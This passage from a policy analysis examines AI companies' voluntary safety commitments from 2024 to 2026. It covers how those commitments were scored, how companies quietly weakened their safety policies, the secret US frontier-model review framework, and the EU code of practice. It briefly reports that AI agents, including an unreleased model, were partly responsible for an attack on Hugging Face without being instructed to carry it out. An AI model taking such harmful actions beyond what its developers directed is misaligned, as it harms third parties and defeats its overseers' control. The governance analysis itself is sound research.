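OpenAI earned the point because it had described an internal service, AccessManager, that controls which employees can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic did not earn it because its published safety policy mentioned tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to weights. However, Anthropic was the only model developer to pass a neighbouring indicator, on programmes to detect insider threats. It seems unlikely that a company with such a programme lets any employee copy its most valuable asset, so the zero may reflect the policy's wording more than how Anthropic guards its weights.

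Other promises were too vague to test fairly. For example, the companies committed "generally" to protecting children. Meta got the point for this commitment because it works with two child-safety organisations. Another scorer could reasonably have refused the point because, as Wang and colleagues noted, encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scoring was also lenient in some places and strict in others. Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI got credit for outside testing because they had taken part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, though the commitment called for a detailed testing regime covering every major release. OpenAI got no credit for a $2 million AI education fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, because the fund's description mentioned what AI can do but not AI's limits or its effects on society.

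### How the sixteen companies scored in 2024

The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The table gives the average for each commitment.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack their own models to find faults | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
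| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on major models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Model weight security had the lowest average score, but the exact figure depends on how one company is scored. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 percent in their summary, with eleven companies at zero. Their detailed results show 23 percent, with ten companies at zero, because there they gave Palantir full marks by default, since it did not appear to develop frontier models.

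Default points matter even more for the highest average, which was for marking AI-generated audio and images. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce such content, and each got all four points by default. The other eight still averaged 84 percent, so defaults don't fully explain the high average, but they do distort comparisons between companies. Palantir earned 14 of the 30 points, seven of them by default, and scored 30 percent on the 23 indicators that applied to it.

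These figures are now a historical baseline, because Wang and colleagues judged OpenAI on o1 and Anthropic on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both companies have long since released better models. Some answers would also be different today. In 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements with CAISI's predecessor. Google DeepMind and Microsoft now have testing agreements with CAISI too, so they would probably also get the point.

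### Silence counts as failure

A company scored zero on an indicator whenever the search found no adequate evidence, but only the sixth of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could therefore have kept its commitment on weight security without disclosing what it had done, and received the same score as one that had done nothing. It might have had a good reason not to publish details, since a detailed account of its defences could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company met each of the weight-security indicators, so others could probably disclose more without harm.

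Relying on published documents can also make companies look better than they are. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, scored nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its researchers admit that they cannot check companies' claims and have to assume that official reports are truthful. OpenAI, which had the highest score for 2024, is now defending itself against California's accusation that it misled the public about its testing. The case concerns later events, so it doesn't prove the earlier score wrong, but it does show how much these scores depend on companies reporting truthfully.

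The institute tries to fill the gaps with a questionnaire, and five of the nine companies answered the latest one. Companies that did not answer were at a disadvantage, because the reviewers had less evidence about them and because answering is itself one of the indicators.

A cautious lawyer might still prefer a bad score to a factual claim that could later support a deception case.

### Safety policies after the Seoul summit

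At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company's central promise was to publish a policy for evaluating and managing severe risks from its models. This is much easier to check than a promise about protecting children, because an auditor only has to see whether the company has published a policy.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. By then, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. Six of the original sixteen were missing from METR's list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Mistral and Z.ai still had no policy in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

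METR also found that all twelve policies describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a model would need stronger protection. Eight give conditions for halting development.

The policies look fairly complete on this evidence, but much weaker in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent.

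The two studies differ most on accountability. METR counted a policy if it stated an intention to set up oversight, while Stelling and colleagues looked for specifics. In the latter study, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and more than half scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk. Only Anthropic described that post in any detail. Both findings can be right because the studies used different criteria, which is a good reason to distrust any claim about how many companies "have" a safety measure if it doesn't explain what counts as having one.

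Three other weaknesses ran through nearly all the policies:

- Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified. They planned for familiar ones, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.
- Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Words such as "severe" and "acceptable" often stood in for anything measurable.
- For the risk of losing control of a model, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do and offered few actual safeguards.

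Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in a young field. The Seoul signatories had not promised to meet the standards of a nuclear plant, so a score of 18 percent doesn't mean that a company broke 82 percent of its promises. A fairer standard is what AI companies have already shown to be possible. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75 percent against a median of 20 percent. Companies also have the weakest excuse in governance, because they can appoint a risk officer without waiting for any scientific advance.

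Vague wording also makes California's S.B. 53 harder to enforce. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation of a developer's own framework. If a company has written only that it "may consider" a pause, it is hard to see what would violate that commitment.

### Companies that weakened their own policies

Companies can also change what they promised. Since January 2026, at least six of the twelve have replaced the policies in force when SaferAI published its scores. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared earlier and later versions of these policies from seven companies, commitment by commitment. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments.

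Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of each revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, disclosed each change. In the eight revisions that came with an account, companies did not mention 30 percent of the changes. The figure is 64 percent if it includes changes described too vaguely to show what had changed or in which direction. By this stricter measure, companies failed to identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments and 52 percent of the strengthened ones.

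The finding about weakening is firmer than the one about disclosure. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the later checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models' coding mostly matched Zhu's on which changes were significant and in which direction they went, but much less on whether a company had properly announced a change. Having Claude assess Anthropic's policy is also a little odd, though the first of these cases shows that Anthropic hardly benefited.

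**Anthropic** made its largest revision in 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu counted 56 weakened commitments, four strengthened ones and 26 additions. Anthropic had been prepared to pause on its own, but under the new policy it would consider a pause depending on what competitors do. The company explained this change at length but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

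**OpenAI** promised in an early version of its policy to "continue to enable external research and government access". It dropped this promise from the next version, leaving only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. OpenAI's published list of twelve changes did not include this one.

Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. It later replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is harder to measure, although the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

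**xAI** revised its policy four times and published no explanation at all.

Counting changes to a policy can miss how much each one matters. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and weakened 11. In its earlier policy, as METR quotes it, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model whose critical risks it could not reduce. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Meta had retreated from its commitment to pause. For a dangerous enough model, that commitment could matter more than the 57 new ones.

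The reviewers found the same retreat at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Competition is the main explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they support the option of a pause, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time and on terms that others can verify. The argument has some force, because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the condition also means the promise has no effect when companies are racing and none wants to stop first, which is when outsiders would most want a pause. Economists expect this kind of free-riding when several companies make voluntary promises.

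According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index suggests that the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement. That was a fair description in July, but a few weeks later the EU gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

To discourage quiet revisions, California's S.B. 53 has since January 2026 required a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found no improvement. By the stricter measure, companies failed to identify 60 percent of changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in five revisions after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but the result isn't surprising, because a company can justify a new policy in general terms without listing everything it has changed.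 Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list their changes.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, drawing on 37 indicators ranging from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The table shows the overall grades alongside the earlier results and each company's promises.

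| Company | White House score, 2024 | Safety policy promised at Seoul | EU code of practice | Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | Signed | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Published | Signed | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published | Declined | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not a signatory | Not published | No public position | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not a signatory | Made no promise | No public position | D- |
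| xAI | Not a signatory | Published | Signed the safety and security chapter | F |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | Made no promise | No public position | F |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | Not published | Signed | F |

The order of the leading companies has barely changed since 2024, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Both studies give credit for disclosure, and the institute's reviewers graded safety policies partly with SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so those grades are not independent of the December 2025 scores. Some indicators, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, also measure opinions more than conduct.

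A separate study, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), measures only openness. The average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may be due to the method, because the researchers changed their criteria and added companies they had never scored before, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Meta's own score also dropped, from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The new entrants cannot explain that drop, though the stricter criteria might explain some of it.

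Stanford University (2025) reported that IBM had the highest transparency score of the thirteen companies. Yet it was only average on the White House commitments and was missing from METR's list of companies with a safety policy. A company can be very open about how it builds a model without telling the public what it would do if the model became dangerous.

### Would the companies have done it anyway?

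The table is weak evidence that signing the EU code makes companies safer, or even more open. The three companies with the best grades all signed it, but they also had the highest White House scores at the end of 2024, seven months before the code existed. Companies that already publish a lot give up little by signing a document that asks them to publish. Mistral also signed and came last, while Meta refused and came fourth. The comparison is also partly circular, because the index counts signing the code in a company's favour.

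*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 39 models that German public authorities might use, assessing how transparent each provider is and how well its model summarises documents and answers questions in German. It can show an authority which providers disclose more. Higher transparency scores for signatories of the EU code would not alone show that signing had changed anything, since signatories may have disclosed more to begin with, and the AI Act's transparency duties apply to providers whether or not they sign. Dalerci and colleagues plan to keep updating their results, which may eventually show whether a provider discloses more after it signs.

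In 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest. On topics such as training data, they earned about five times as many points on average. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

Wang and colleagues found a similar divide among the White House signatories. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for frontier developers, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten averaged 41. Membership accounts for about 7 percentage points of the gap, because it normally earned a company two of the 30 points. The rest could reflect bigger safety teams, closer public attention or a stronger wish to keep the promises. All sixteen companies had signed, so the study had no non-signatories to compare them with.

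The scores also don't show which practices were new. All sixteen companies published the capabilities of their models, which any company would do to sell them. A company may also have tested its models for faults before 2023 and simply continued. Wang and colleagues credited such work whatever the reason for it, so the 53 percent figure measures how closely companies' published conduct matched the promises, not how much the promises changed that conduct.

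The Seoul commitments offer better evidence of an effect. METR's first report on safety policies, in August 2024, covered three. Sixteen months later there were twelve, including policies from companies such as Naver and G42 that had faced much less public pressure than OpenAI or Google. In the table, five of the seven companies that signed at Seoul have published a policy, and neither of the two that didn't sign has. The commitments probably led some companies to write a policy they would not otherwise have written, or to write it sooner. But there are other explanations. The EU enacted the AI Act a month after the summit, which gave companies a legal reason to prepare. The two that didn't sign are both Chinese, and their government relies less on voluntary public documents.

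A stronger study would score the same companies before and after they signed and compare them with companies that signed later or not at all, much as economists compared banks with lenders outside the regulators' reach. Apple joined the White House commitments a year after the first group and could have served as a comparison, but nobody appears to have used it that way. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should instead publish a report about six months after making a promise, explaining what they did about each part and what they changed because of the promise. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions.

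A proper comparison is still possible for the Joint Commitment of September 2026. Zhu has archived the companies' earlier safety policies, so researchers could score the signatories and their competitors as they stood before the signing and again in a year.

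## Case history: the US voluntary framework of 2026

Six AI companies signed the Joint Commitment at the end of a four-month effort by the White House to see dangerous models early without asking Congress for a law. President Trump signed an executive order in June, officials finished a framework in August and kept it secret, and the companies made their public promises in September. During the same months, the government also used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, which did not require Anthropic's consent.

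### From Mythos to the June order

The administration favoured fast development with few guardrails until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model led it to change its attitude. In April Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. When Anthropic wanted to add another 70, the White House objected on national security grounds. No published guidance would have helped Anthropic predict that objection.

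On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios called this a "sharp change" of approach in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Trump was due to sign an executive order in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he disliked the text and cancelled the event. He told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS. The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days.

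Section 3 of the White House text gave officials until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The process would include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government early access if it was, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next.

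The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, not from the public release. If a developer plans to let banks try a model from 1 October and sell it to everyone from 1 November, the government's access could start on 1 September, two months before the public release. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release, which makes the possible delay look shorter than it is. The order does not explain how to count the days if a company skips the partner stage.

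The order's threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered. The order also leaves the key term undefined, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in July in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Section 4 has received less attention but poses a greater risk to developers. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, and it specifically mentions AI agents. Ropes & Gray advised companies whose agents work on other people's systems to check their controls, while noting that the Supreme Court read the main federal hacking statute narrowly in 2021. In a case over the Hugging Face attack, a prosecutor would have to prove criminal intent, which is hard when nobody at OpenAI told the agents to carry it out. But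 the order does not exempt a developer that has shown its model to the government.

### The export control

The export control of 12 June barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS, while the Congressional Research Service describes it as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The Service suggests that Congress consider how such action affects companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary order.

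At the start of the month, by contrast, the White House had denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models, according to the lawyers Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The directive did not depend on the order's mechanisms, which were not yet in place. Officials had not finished a benchmark, set a threshold or written any terms for a review.

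Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department and had chosen to hold Mythos back from general release, so it would have been an odd company to make an example of. No public evidence shows that officials meant to punish it, and alarm about what the model could do is enough to explain their actions. For other developers' planning, the motive matters less than the fact that a cooperative company could lose its foreign users at short notice.

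Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested a Mythos model in July. The block on foreign access had therefore either ended or allowed exceptions by then.

Also in June, the White House issued a directive that curbed CAISI, the government's own testing body, according to Gizmodo. Developers that had spent months learning CAISI's expectations now had to learn those of the National Security Agency (NSA), whose tests are classified.

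### The framework nobody published

In early July, officials and companies were discussing benchmarks, timelines and who could have access to the models, and they might announce the result within a week, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. No announcement came within the week. On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

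Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies discussed the framework at the White House the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the talks who said there was no plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished, and no news organisation seems to have reported its release since.

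It isn't clear what the companies accepted. Nolan writes that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreement. Both could be right if staff informally approved the text and nobody signed anything. Unlike the companies at the meeting, their competitors and investors don't know what happened.

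Most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. According to Nolan, the framework covers models that are closed-source (the developer keeps the weights to itself), state of the art, and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If the leaks are accurate, the framework's definition may be wider than the order's, because a model can threaten national security in ways other than hacking.

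Officials reportedly want to test models that are nearly ready to launch. This makes the test more useful, since an early version may behave quite differently from the finished product, but it also makes the delay more expensive, because the model could otherwise be earning money. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees would have only limited use of it. This restriction would immediately affect a laboratory that relies on its newest model for research.

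The restriction on staff is notable because some of the trouble has come from internal use. Nolan reports that an unreleased model was partly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A review of nearly finished models would probably have come too late to prevent it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, complains that the leaked contents do not address many core safety concerns.

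Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are apparently exempt, according to three people who spoke to reporters (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Yet some companies that make such models told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could submit one, or what would happen if they did.

This secrecy goes further than the order required. Section 3(a) makes the benchmarking process classified, but section 3(b), which covers the framework, doesn't use the word "classified". Officials could have published the timetable, the rules on staff access and the procedure for asking whether a model is covered without revealing any hacking tests. The law that requires agencies to publish their policies exempts classified material, but not material that officials merely prefer to keep private.

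### The promises of 29 September

The Joint Commitment covers how companies run themselves, unlike the June order, which covers what they show the government. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the commitment. According to Duball, they promised controls to monitor a model's capabilities and how well it follows its developer's intentions, outside evaluation, and an independent board committee to review internal progress reports. Microsoft attended the August meeting but did not sign.

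On paper, these controls come closer to addressing the Hugging Face problem than a pre-launch review does, because they would apply while a model is still inside the company. But the assessment requirements are broad, and the company's own board committee reads the reports. An outsider could confirm that the committee exists but would have trouble checking whether it does anything.

Trump called the document "a form of protection", in remarks quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). He presumably meant protection for the public. The document did not shield its signatories from investigation. Within a day of his remarks, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating two of them.

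Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the commitment "is a start", and its text leaves room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. A signatory therefore has no basis for assuming that the federal government will never ask for more than the four points.

### What a developer could know

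The table gives the position of a developer at each date, using the published texts and, for August, the leaks.

| Date and developer | Is its model covered? | What does review involve? | What would refusal cost? | Does taking part protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June, any developer | Unknown until officials set a threshold | Up to 30 days' access, terms unwritten | No penalty | No enforceable rights |
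| 12 June, any developer | Still unknown | Still unwritten | No penalty, but officials can restrict a model by other means | Cooperation had not spared Anthropic |
| 4 August, at the meeting | It can ask, but key terms are reportedly undefined | A nearly finished model, with limits on staff access | No announced penalty | No announced protection |
| 4 August, not at the meeting | Probably not, if the model is open-weight | Known only from leaks | Unknown | Unknown |
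| 29 September, signatory | The promises cover its frontier models | Outside evaluation and a board committee | No announced penalty for breaking a promise | No, and a broken promise could support a deception case |

Developers in the process knew more in August than in June, but mostly about procedure. They still couldn't tell in advance whether a model would cross the threshold, because the NSA decides this using tests that developers may never see. But the right to ask is valuable, because a company that gets a clear answer six months before launch can plan around it. Few earlier voluntary schemes offered anything similar.

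The consequences of refusing are the hardest to estimate. The order sets no penalty, but Ropes & Gray warned that companies that stay out may face informal pressure and damage to their reputation, especially once their peers take part. The firm also expects voluntary frameworks with wide participation to become a standard of care, the level of caution a court expects. That seems less likely while the framework stays secret, because an injured person would need to know what it contains to show that a careful company would have followed it.

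Money may be a stronger reason to take part. Three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies in a separate memorandum to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff, so the government may be a large customer for the models it reviews. A company that needed officials to lift an export restriction would be in a similar position to Parrillo's drug makers, who do what the regulator wants because they need its approval.

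Taking part has drawbacks too. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of the company's own test attacks on it. Federal systems would then hold sensitive details that hackers would want. A foreign developer's home government may also object to the developer giving an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

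One part of the order, a clearinghouse where companies and officials share information about software weaknesses, may come with legal protection. Ropes & Gray notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may shield such sharing from some lawsuits and antitrust claims if a company stays within the statute's terms. Outside those terms, a court could order the company to hand over what it had shared. The protection comes from the 2015 act rather than the order, and there is no equivalent for companies that give the government access to a model.

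### What an enforcer could know

The order gives the NSA no power to demand a model. If a developer doesn't volunteer one, the agency may have to wait for the public release to test it. The leaked framework also splits the review among officials from several agencies, so it isn't clear who would decide that a model was too dangerous or who would tell the company.

An official who reached that conclusion would have to use a legal power from outside the order, such as export control. The order doesn't change those powers, since section 5(a) preserves the agencies' existing authority. So the Justice Department could prosecute a company that had submitted every model for review, and it wouldn't have to explain the change in approach.

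But enforcers might have trouble using what the reviewers learned. The order subjects early access to confidentiality, use and nondisclosure requirements, and the terms are secret. If they forbid reviewers to pass information on, an investigator at the Federal Trade Commission could spend a year reconstructing facts that the NSA already has. State officials have even less access. California's Attorney General cannot cite a classified threshold in open court, where a judge would reasonably want to know what it was.

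The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies must carry out the order with existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in 2027. It adds that a voluntary scheme can miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the problem.

### The case for doing it this way

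The administration can fairly claim to have acted quickly. By the White House's account, officials met the 60-day deadline. Congress was deadlocked and the President opposed a statute, so the alternative in June was no review at all.

There is also a good argument for keeping the tests secret. A published hacking benchmark would show foreign governments which attacks American officials worry about most, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. In their open letter to the President, the critics at Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups concede that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

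Supporters of self-regulation like its flexibility. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the commitment as a positive step in many ways but one that leaves other questions unanswered. Trump argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect the models because "they're very complex". Tim Wu's defence of informal threats in fast-changing industries might also apply to the order, but he was defending warnings that companies could read.

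The complexity of frontier AI is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules in 2026, but a poor reason to leave companies to check themselves. Banks and nuclear plants are complex too, and governments deal with that by hiring experts.

### The objections

The letter of 9 September came from groups that seldom agree, including Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They want the White House to publish the framework's standards, structure and operating details. Their main economic objection is that sharing the text only with the largest companies helps those companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor, reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the August preview.

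A large laboratory that has seen the framework can prepare its evidence and plan its launch dates around a review, while a small one has to guess. Customers may also come to prefer models that they think the government has approved. The order gives some reason to expect this, since Section 2 directs officials to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A developer whose model isn't covered may find it harder to win those customers.

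However, a developer outside the framework also avoids the delay. Nolan reports that some people think the exemption for open-weight models could help companies trying to catch up. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether buyers treat the review as a seal of approval, and four months after the meeting there is little evidence either way. The exemption is a more serious problem for security. The US government is very worried about open-weight models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The framework apparently doesn't cover these models, and probably couldn't, because a Chinese company is unlikely to submit its next model to the NSA voluntarily.

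Adam Thierer of R Street told Nolan that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach, and called it a "de facto licensing regime". The first claim is easier to defend than the second. The government's demands did change in ways no developer could have foreseen, above all on 12 June. The review period is a poor example, though, because the 90-day version was only a draft and the period in the August leaks is still 30 days. The licensing claim is weaker because a licensing regime requires companies to get permission before they act, and a developer can still lawfully release a frontier model without showing it to the federal government.

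A developer that disagrees with the NSA can ignore it and go ahead, which is the best reply to the argument in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) that secret thresholds act as a gate companies can't challenge. But since June, the developer has had to consider whether officials would respond with an export control, and it can't look up when they would. The government could easily give written reasons and have a second official hear appeals, and neither would require it to publish the tests.

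Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, objects to who is in charge. She told Nolan that the job "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants strong legal liability and regulation, according to Duball, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions. Full disclosure by the White House would not resolve his objection.

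### The bills before Congress

In December 2026 Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison published that month by the news site Transformer. None is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Trahan's revised version, sets no binding federal safety standards.
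- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

No developer can count on credit under any of these bills for having joined the 2026 framework. Congress could add a clause granting it, but the credit would have limited value. Approval under Schiff's bill would concern a particular model, and a review that the NSA finished in autumn 2026 would reveal little about a model trained two years later. Liability under the SAFE AI Act depends on what a model does to other people, so a past review would at best be evidence that the developer had been careful. The most useful thing a company could carry over would be staff who know how to prepare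 a model for government testers, and the new regulator might even hire some of the same testers.

A regulator would also find it hard to award credit fairly while the framework is secret, because it would have to decide whether a company had met terms that its competitors had not been able to read. In September, the 28 groups told the President that Congress needs to see the framework to write good law.

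The proposals have also changed so quickly that relying on them is risky. In early June, a bipartisan discussion draft would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer that had delayed preparing for California's S.B. 53 in the hope of federal relief would have gained nothing. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it this month, developers would be relying on an unpublished framework and one page of promises until the middle of 2028.

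## Case history: the EU code of practice before enforcement

European officials, unlike their American counterparts, had a statute with fixed dates. But for a year from 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models had duties that the AI Office could not yet enforce. They had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model carried systemic risk, its provider also had to test it, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Much of the wording was too general to act on. Article 55, for example, requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" without defining "adequate".

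The Commission published two non-binding documents in July 2025 to help providers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July, describes measures that providers can take. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while its safety and security chapter is for those whose models carry systemic risk. The guidelines, published on 18 July, explain which companies have duties.

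The code and the guidelines both came late for companies that wanted to plan. Article 56 required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted. The code appeared ten weeks later, so companies had 23 days to read it, decide whether to sign and change their practices, and only 15 days with the guidelines. The drafting process may explain some of the delay. *Delayed, Yet Full of Promise* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) reports that independent experts worked on the code with more than 1,400 stakeholders.

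The year without enforcement made the lateness less harmful. The Commission said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith during that year even if they had not yet carried out every measure. In its guidelines, it also invited companies that expected difficulties to explain how and when they would comply. From August 2026, however, it would fine providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". This wording suggests that the Commission cared more about whether a company complied on that date than about faults it had already corrected, but it does not guarantee that the Commission would ignore those faults.

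Some companies used the year poorly. Many published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some may have been relying on the later deadline for older models, but the Commission had supplied a template for the summary, so these companies had little reason to blame unclear law. The lack of a penalty probably mattered more to them than any lack of certainty.

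### What a company gets by signing

Under the AI Act, only compliance with harmonised standards gives providers a presumption of conformity, so following the code does not. Article 53(4), in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, makes this distinction for the duties of all providers, and Article 55(2) makes it for systemic-risk models. The EU kept the distinction when it amended the Act in July 2026. Many descriptions of the code overlook it and give the code more legal force than it has. For example, the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that EU regulators "will assume" that providers who follow the code meet the Act's requirements.

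Suppose thieves bribe an employee to copy a provider's model, and the AI Office investigates whether the provider's security was adequate. If a harmonised standard covers insider theft and the provider met it, the Office has to presume that the provider complied with the Act, and needs good reasons to conclude otherwise. If the provider instead followed every security measure in the code, its records are useful evidence, but the Office can still decide that adequate protection required more, and the provider has to argue its case without that presumption.

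In practice the difference may be smaller. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate on 1 August 2025. It would be awkward for the Commission to fine a company for doing what an approved code recommends, and the company could claim a legitimate expectation that it would not be fined. Article 101 also allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, and following an approved code is a reasonable defence against a charge of negligence.

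Article 101 requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, but does not require it to reduce the fine because of them. In its guidelines, the Commission says only that it "may" treat commitments a company has carried out as a mitigating factor.

The more immediate benefit of signing is easier supervision. The Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow the code, so they know what officials will look for. A provider that does not sign must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

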